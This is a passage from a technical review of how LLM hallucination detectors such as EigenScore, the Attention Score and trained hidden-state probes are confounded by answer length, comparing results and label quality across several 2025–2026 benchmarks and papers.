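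Another option is to choose the answers so that both classes have the same lengths. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) did this for four models and two datasets of questions answered from retrieved passages. After they matched the classes within word-count bins, length alone scored between 0.500 and 0.530, while perplexity scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

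Those high figures depend on how the hallucinations were made. A language model made each one by inserting a single unsupported detail into a short answer, so perplexity may partly detect the edit itself. On 875 human-annotated answers from RAGTruth, perplexity averaged only 0.584.

Matching can also discard much of the data. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) applied it to scores based on hidden states in a related task, detecting unusual inputs. The scores performed well on the raw data but not when compared at shared lengths. However, on one dataset the matched test kept only 30% of the valid inputs, so its result may not hold for the rest.

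### A trained probe on RAGTruth

Controlling for length reduces one hidden-state detector's performance very little. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained classifiers on RAGTruth's human annotations, counting a response as hallucinated if any part of it was unsupported. They used 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. The test responses were divided equally among six models and three tasks (question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text), and 34.9% of them were hallucinated.

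The detector runs a separate language model over the source documents, the question and the finished response, without generating any text. It averages that model's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers and feeds them to a logistic regression. Rathmayr and colleagues tried four language models as the reader, Qwen2.5 at three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, and got AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894.

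Response length alone scored 0.664. The best probe, which used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when responses were compared only within length deciles. The within-decile score for length isn't reported, but any length signal that remains within the deciles can't be large enough to explain the probe's 0.881.

The results by task support this. Length scored 0.712 on question answering but was almost useless on summarisation (0.515) and data-to-text (0.482). The probe scored 0.838 and 0.880 on those two tasks.

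Holding length fixed leaves other differences between answers uncontrolled, and one of these, the mix of tasks, inflates the probe's result more than length does. The share of hallucinated responses ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by recognising the task. Averaging the probe's AUROC over the three tasks gives 0.859, which is 0.035 below the pooled figure. Controlling for length lowers the pooled figure by 0.013.

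The probe is supervised, so its results don't extend to EigenScore, the Hidden Score or the Attention Score. Training fits the probe to whatever predicts the annotations across thousands of dimensions. The training-free scores reduce the internal states to one number with a formula chosen in advance, which may discard the useful information. The hidden states evidently contain information about unsupported claims beyond what length provides, but we can't tell from the probe whether a log-determinant captures any of it.

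*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results separately for each length bin, which can show where a detector gets worse. Its detector, which also reads latent states, scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in the four length quartiles and 0.865 in the longest tenth. That tenth has only 31 cases, so the drop may be noise. The paper says the quartile results prove that its detector's advantage over an external judge isn't confounded by length. This claim is too strong, because lengths within the top quartile still range from 174 to 854 characters.

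### Subtracting the length trend

Regression avoids bins. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses it to correct the detector itself. The detector's score is u, and the number of tokens in the answer is n.

1. On a set of training answers, fit a straight line û = αn + β that predicts the score from length. This step needs no correctness labels.
2. For each new answer, subtract the prediction. The corrected score is u − û, so it is positive if the answer looks more doubtful than usual for its length.
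3. If quality really changes with length on this task, fit a second line q̂ = δn + γ that predicts quality from length. This step needs labels. The corrected score is then u − û − q̂.

For example, suppose the predicted score for an answer of n tokens is û = 0.02n + 0.3. A 10-token answer with a score of 0.6 is 0.1 above its predicted score, and a 40-token answer with a score of 1.0 is 0.1 below, so the correction makes the shorter answer more suspicious. If accuracy also falls with length as q̂ = 0.9 − 0.01n, subtracting q̂ in the third step gives the short answer −0.7 and the long one −0.6, which makes the long answer more suspicious again. This subtraction makes sense only if the score and the quality measure are on comparable scales.

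Vashurin and colleagues used the two-step version for translation, where they found that quality hardly depended on length. They used the three-step version for summaries (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured success with the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how much average quality improves as one rejects the most doubtful answers. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The table gives the average gain from the correction, with translation quality measured by Comet.

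| Detector | Translation | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Entropy over samples | +0.07 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Same, divided by length | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Lexical similarity of samples | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Some individual gains were much larger. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of Finnish-to-English translations, the score for sequence probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47. Perplexity and mean token entropy also improved, even though they already divide by length, so dividing had not removed their dependence on length. None of the six detectors reads hidden states or attention maps.

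The gains on mathematics should be interpreted differently from those on translation. For Llama, perplexity fell as answers got longer, but so did accuracy. The correction removes perplexity's trend with length and then adds accuracy's trend, so longer answers count as riskier. Some of perplexity's gain therefore comes from using length as evidence of error. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but the gain doesn't show that perplexity contains any information besides length.

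A linear fit is also a strong assumption. Quadratic and cubic curves did not consistently improve on it for translation, but short question answering may be different, since *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* found that uncertainty rises sharply at around three tokens. If the true trend bends there, a score corrected with a straight line will still depend on length.

### When removing length removes evidence

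If wrong answers really are longer, holding length fixed makes a detector that responds to length look worse than it would be in use. In the example with 20 answers, the score of the detector that combines length with the error finder drops from 0.88 to 0.75. A user who removed length from this detector would lower its score by 0.13 without any benefit.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), eight models attempted competition mathematics problems. A program compared only the final answer with the reference, so extra words could not cause a right answer to be marked wrong. On the MATH-500 problems, shorter outputs were still much more likely to be right. Length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, probably because harder problems need longer solutions.

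Althoubi then regressed several detectors' scores on length, using ranks instead of raw values. Length itself fell to exactly 0.500, as it must. A detector that counts hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" fell from 0.807 to 0.474 for one model, so its earlier score had come from length. A probe that reads the last token's hidden state went from 0.466 to 0.510. The corrected figure is the right one for studying what the probe has learned, but someone choosing which solutions to check by hand would lose an excellent guide by discarding length.

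Regression can also create a new bias. For another model, the hedging count fell from 0.467 to 0.148, far below chance, possibly because of ties. If most outputs contain no hedging words, they all have the same raw score, and subtracting a length trend gives them different scores that depend only on length, in the wrong direction. EigenScore may have a similar problem, because it has many low values where the ten samples are identical.

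On short factual questions, it is harder to say whether removing length is a mistake, because the link between length and error in *The Illusion of Progress* may come partly from the judge. Stratified AUROC can't settle this, because it ignores pairs of answers that differ in length.

The added-value test avoids having to choose. It starts with a classifier that predicts correctness from length, adds the detector's score as a second input, and measures how much the AUROC improves. In Li and colleagues' data, predictive entropy, a score based on token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.617, lower than the 0.663 for length in tokens. Adding it to length still raised the AUROC by 0.041, and the gain was significant in 12 of 20 settings. Sequence probability had almost the same AUROC as predictive entropy, 0.621, but adding it to length raised the AUROC by only 0.018, and the gain was significant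 in 5 settings. Plain AUROCs would not have shown this difference, or that adding either score to length helps.

This test can mislead if the first classifier models length poorly. Suppose the risk of error jumps at three tokens and then stays flat, but the classifier uses a single linear term for length. A detector that only tracks that jump will appear to add information beyond length. Giving the classifier separate length bins, and testing on answers it was not trained on, reduces the problem.

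### No length-stratified figures for the training-free scores

No published work appears to report a length-stratified AUROC for EigenScore, the Hidden Score or the Attention Score. The closest work, *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026), studies other features of attention maps. It treats each map as a network that carries information between tokens and measures how freely that information flows. Controlling for length lowered the raw AUROCs of such features by up to 0.28, and the paper's main measure retained AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84. But high values indicated hallucination on one dataset and low values on another, so a user would need some labelled answers to know how to interpret the score.

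Published figures allow a rough estimate of EigenScore's AUROC among answers of equal length. *The Illusion of Progress* gives EigenScore's AUROC on the judge's labels, the AUROC of mean answer length over the same ten samples, and the correlation between EigenScore and length. If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread in both classes, and the correlation applies to mean length, EigenScore's AUROC at equal length would be about 0.56 for Mistral and 0.57 for Llama without examples in the prompt. With examples, it would be about 0.51 and 0.63.

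The two measures correlate so strongly that small changes in any of the inputs change these estimates a lot. The published correlations also may not apply to both prompts or to mean length. A direct calculation would need only the stored scores, labels and token counts.

The measurement would also have to hold the right length fixed for each method. That is the mean length of the ten samples for EigenScore, and the lengths of both the prompt and the answer for LLM-Check's scores.

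Holding length fixed could even improve the Hidden Score's measured performance. If the score falls with length, as in the idealised calculation, differences in length may be masking some of its ability to detect hallucinations.

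## Later benchmarks: do the training-free scores hold up without overlap labels?

Other groups have tested EigenScore and the Attention Score on new models and data, mostly with labels that don't depend on word overlap. These tests have not reproduced EigenScore's lead over simpler ways of comparing sampled answers. Results for the Attention Score conflict, even between two papers with the same first author.

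*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) included EigenScore in large comparisons of detectors. Three other papers used the Attention Score as a baseline for a trained detector: *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a 2025 paper on attention maps by Binkowski and colleagues, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026). None of the five tested the Hidden Score.

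| Study | Score tested | Source of labels | Length or text-only control | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | EigenScore | labels supplied with six datasets | text-only baseline | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Li and colleagues | EigenScore | GPT-4o-mini | none | 0.59 to 0.64 on question answering |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention Score | unclear | none | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| Binkowski and colleagues, 2025 | Attention Score | GPT-4o-mini | none | 0.49 to 0.59 |
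| Binkowski and colleagues, 2026 | Attention Score | GPT-4.1, or a program for one arithmetic set | none | 0.64 to 0.77 |

### A baseline that reads only the text

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with twelve models, but they ran all 22 only on Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A detector that reads hidden states while the model processes such a prompt may only detect which answer matches the one marked correct.

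To measure how much the text alone gives away, they built a baseline that never runs the model. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more (a method called TF-IDF), and takes the cosine between two lists:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flagged a detector's AUROC as a likely artefact if it was within 0.05 of the baseline's on the same dataset.

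The printed formula can't be exactly what their program computes, because it gives the same number for the right and wrong answers to a question. With one of each per question, the AUROC would be 0.5. The program presumably compares the answer being scored with the reference. A correct answer then matches itself or a close copy, so an AUROC of 0.98 is unsurprising. The baseline does show that comparing an answer with the reference is enough to recover the label, and a model with the reference in its prompt could make that comparison. It doesn't show that hallucinated answers have a recognisable style of their own.

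A second test is more convincing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced DRIFT, a trained detector that scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. They don't say how they labelled the new answers, but the drop strongly suggests that most of the first result came from the way the dataset was built.

### Trained probes at 0.91 and EigenScore at 0.50

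The prompts for the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, don't contain the answers. HaluBench's labels come from an LLM judge and RAGTruth's from human annotators. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | Trained on correctness labels | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
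| MIND | no | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | no | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | no | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Text-only baseline | no | 0.77 | not applicable |

SAPLMA, a 2023 method, trains a classifier on the last token's hidden state at one layer. DRIFT trains on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. Each averaged 0.879 on HaluBench over the twelve models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. MIND, HaloScope and HalluShift use hidden states without correctness labels.

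Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every label-free method is near chance on these two datasets. That is fair for EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT, but too strong for the two methods that score 0.67 on HaluBench. HalluShift's 0.31 would also become 0.69 if high scores were taken to indicate correct answers. The paper describes the text-only baseline, a simple comparison of wording, as at chance on freely generated answers, but its table lists 0.77 for that baseline on HaluBench. The trained probes therefore lead the baseline there by 0.14, much less than their lead over chance.

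The paper has other inconsistencies. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in the table that verifies high results. On HaluBench it is 0.915 in one place and 0.804 in another, where it is the baseline for tests of transfer between datasets. Five of the six datasets have about 500 items each, and the stated test set is a fifth of that, about 100 answers. DRIFT's 95% interval on HaluBench should then be about ±0.06, but the printed interval is ±0.025. That is about right for all 500 answers, so the scores may come from cross-validation over the whole dataset. Results are similar across twelve models, so trained probes plausibly do well on HaluBench, but small differences between methods mean little.

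### Why the 0.50 for EigenScore is weak evidence

EigenScore compares newly sampled answers to a question with one another and does not use the labeled answer. If a dataset lists each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the model gets only the question, EigenScore gives both entries the same score apart from sampling noise. Its AUROC must then be about 0.5, however well it works on the model's own answers. HaluEval and MedHallu each have 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers, built as pairs, and EigenScore's AUROC was exactly 0.50 on both.

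RAGTruth has a similar problem. Six older models generated its responses, which annotators labelled in or before 2024. Variation among Llama-3.3-70B's answers can be a sign that a question is difficult, but it can't show whether another model's response to it contains an error. *LLM-Check*'s test of EigenScore on FAVA had the same flaw.

The sampling is also in doubt. According to the appendix, every generation pass used a temperature of 0, with no randomness. If that includes EigenScore's samples, they would all be identical, and the score would depend only on the size of a single hidden-state vector. The appendix may be wrong, since identical samples could not have given the activation-variance method an AUROC of 0.78. That method, the most similar to EigenScore in the paper, trains a classifier on how much the hidden states vary across ten samples. It also scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain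 and Kantarcioglu attribute this to a reversed signal, because models repeat popular myths confidently, but a classifier trained on TruthfulQA's labels should have learned to reverse the signal.

They stored the models' weights in 4-bit precision so that the largest would fit in memory. The rounding changes the hidden states slightly. A trained probe can adapt because it learns from the same rounded model, but EigenScore's formula is fixed. They did not run the detectors at full precision, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also wrote their own versions of several methods, including MIND, PRISM and SAPLMA, so a low score for one of these may be partly due to the new code.

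*PARALLAX* is therefore useful mainly as a warning about datasets that include the answer in the prompt, and it provides little evidence on whether EigenScore works on a model's own answers.

### RAGTruth in other studies

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark because, they say, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. Their table has two exceptions: activation variance scored 0.78, and PRISM, another trained probe, scored 0.39. Other studies have also reported much better results on this dataset.

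| Study | Labels | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | human | SAPLMA | 0.46 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | human | EigenScore | 0.50 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, on new answers | SAPLMA | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, on new answers | Perplexity | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, on new answers | EigenScore | 0.53 to 0.56 |
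| Rathmayr and colleagues | human | Trained probe | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | human | Response length | 0.66 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | human | Token count | 0.69 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | human | EigenScore | 0.44 |

If counting tokens gives an AUROC of 0.66 or more on the human labels, a result near chance for almost every detector points to a problem with the experiment. Sample size could partly explain this. With 100 test answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so values from 0.43 to 0.57 are consistent with detectors that have no predictive power, but also with some that have a little. The probes also had only 400 training answers, compared with 15,090 for Rathmayr and colleagues. The small training set may not be the whole explanation, because DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

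Mismatched labels could also explain the poor results on RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* describes RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely and experts label the response afterwards. But the experts can't have labelled Llama-3.3-70B's responses, because it wasn't one of the six models whose responses are in the dataset. If the detectors read new responses from Llama but the labels came from the original ones, every detector would perform at chance. If Llama instead read the original responses, the labels are fine and the poor results need another explanation. The paper doesn't make clear which happened.

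EigenScore is near or below chance on RAGTruth in all three studies. The *OpenHalDet* result is the most informative because its labels describe answers from the same model that produced the samples. This result also fits the idea that EigenScore stops working on long texts because the samples always differ in wording.

### EigenScore in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Four models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, each wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Its first rule was to accept any answer that agrees with one of the listed correct answers, so extra true detail should not count against an answer. The rules don't clearly cover a correct answer with a false detail added. Li and colleagues left abstentions out of the AUROC so that a detector could not gain by recognising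 refusals. They describe the labels as a consistent, though not human-certified, way to compare detectors.

These are the average AUROCs over eight question-answering datasets.

| Model | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.657 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.645 | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.666 |
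| Qwen3-14B | 0.598 | 0.609 | 0.587 | 0.672 |

Lexical similarity was usually the strongest baseline in *INSIDE*, where EigenScore beat it on most datasets. Here, lexical similarity matched or beat EigenScore for all four models. Both methods used the same five samples per question, and reading hidden states brought no gain over comparing words. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did better than both.

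EigenScore works to some extent. Its results of 0.59 to 0.64 are above chance and close to the 0.61 that Agnimo and colleagues found on short factual questions, also with a judge's labels and without refusals. Janiak and colleagues reported somewhat higher figures, but they counted refusals as hallucinations.

However, *OpenHalDet*'s version of EigenScore differs from the original. It uses five samples instead of ten, a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the last layer instead of the middle one. It also averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens, whereas *INSIDE* used only the last token's. Any of these changes could have weakened it. Two of the eight datasets are also multiple-choice, so the answer may be a single letter, which is quite unlike the data EigenScore was designed for. EigenScore's original lead doesn't carry over to this setup, but a closer copy of the method might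 do better.

EigenScore's results outside question answering are more mixed. It scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on summaries and between 0.66 and 0.82 on mathematics. The 0.82 was for Qwen3-14B, where lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy scored the same. Answer length could explain much of the mathematics scores, since Althoubi found that length alone predicted errors on competition problems with an AUROC above 0.8. *OpenHalDet* has no length baseline, although its pipeline stores the number of tokens in every answer.

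### Two sets of results for the Attention Score

Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found that the Attention Score performed close to chance on six question-answering datasets. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. In their twelve comparisons, perplexity scored higher than the Attention Score in nine, and length-normalised entropy did so in all twelve.

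The source of Zhang and colleagues' labels is less clear. They say the labels come from "annotated hallucination datasets", but SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA supply only reference answers, and the paper doesn't say how they judged whether each model's answer matched the reference. If they used word overlap, the Attention Score's true performance could be better or worse than these figures, depending on how the score varied with length. Their results therefore can't be counted as a test that avoids overlap labels.

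The 2026 paper gives much higher figures than the 2025 paper. The two share five datasets and three models. The table compares their results for Llama-3.1-8B and also shows those of a classifier trained on the log-determinants of the individual attention heads.

| Dataset | Attention Score, 2025 | Attention Score, 2026 | Trained version, 2025 | Trained version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.827 | 0.849 |
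| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.677 | 0.793 | 0.759 |
| SQuAD | 0.538 | 0.656 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.678 | 0.842 | 0.827 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.765 |

The Attention Score rose by between 0.12 and 0.18, while the trained version changed little and fell on three of the five datasets. If the new answers had been easier to classify, the trained version should have improved as well. Binkowski and colleagues don't discuss the difference. They changed the judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 and lowered the temperature from 1.0 in the earlier table to 0.1. They may also have changed how they combine the heads and layers into one number, which would affect the untrained score most.

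Length is another possible cause. In their 2026 paper, Binkowski and colleagues say that Sriramanan and colleagues observed lower Attention Scores for hallucinated text, but *LLM-Check* reported higher ones. If Binkowski and colleagues treated low scores as a sign of hallucination, they reversed the original detector. Because the score falls with length in the idealised calculation, the reversed detector would flag long answers, and a length baseline can reach an AUROC near 0.7. This is only a guess, because the paper reports neither answer lengths nor the direction it used.

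None of these papers repeated the test on FAVA, where the Attention Score had its best original result, so whether the original version beats a token count on long passages is still untested.

### Trained probes need the same controls

The trained probes have much higher AUROCs than EigenScore or the Attention Score in most of these comparisons, but a probe can also learn that the hallucinated answers in its training data are longer or use different words. DRIFT's drop on HaluEval suggests that it learned something like this.

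Probes may also score lower in later benchmarks than in the papers that introduced them. Zhang and colleagues' ICR Probe, which compares the changes in a model's hidden states with its attention weights, scored between 0.73 and 0.84 in their tests but only 0.58 to 0.61 on the question-answering datasets in *OpenHalDet*. The gap is large, though this isn't a direct replication because the models and most of the datasets differ.

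The text-only baseline in *PARALLAX* is a useful but weak check on a trained probe. It reduces each answer to one similarity score and has no training step, while DRIFT fits weights to 49,164 inputs. A probe could beat it by 0.14 on HaluBench just by learning which words are common in hallucinated answers. A fairer control would train a classifier on the answer's words and length, using the same training and test answers as the probe. Rathmayr and colleagues controlled for length alone and found that a probe still had an AUROC of 0.881 within length deciles. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report no equivalent figure for SAPLMA or DRIFT, so it isn't known how much of the probes' 0.91 on HaluBench would remain after controlling for length.
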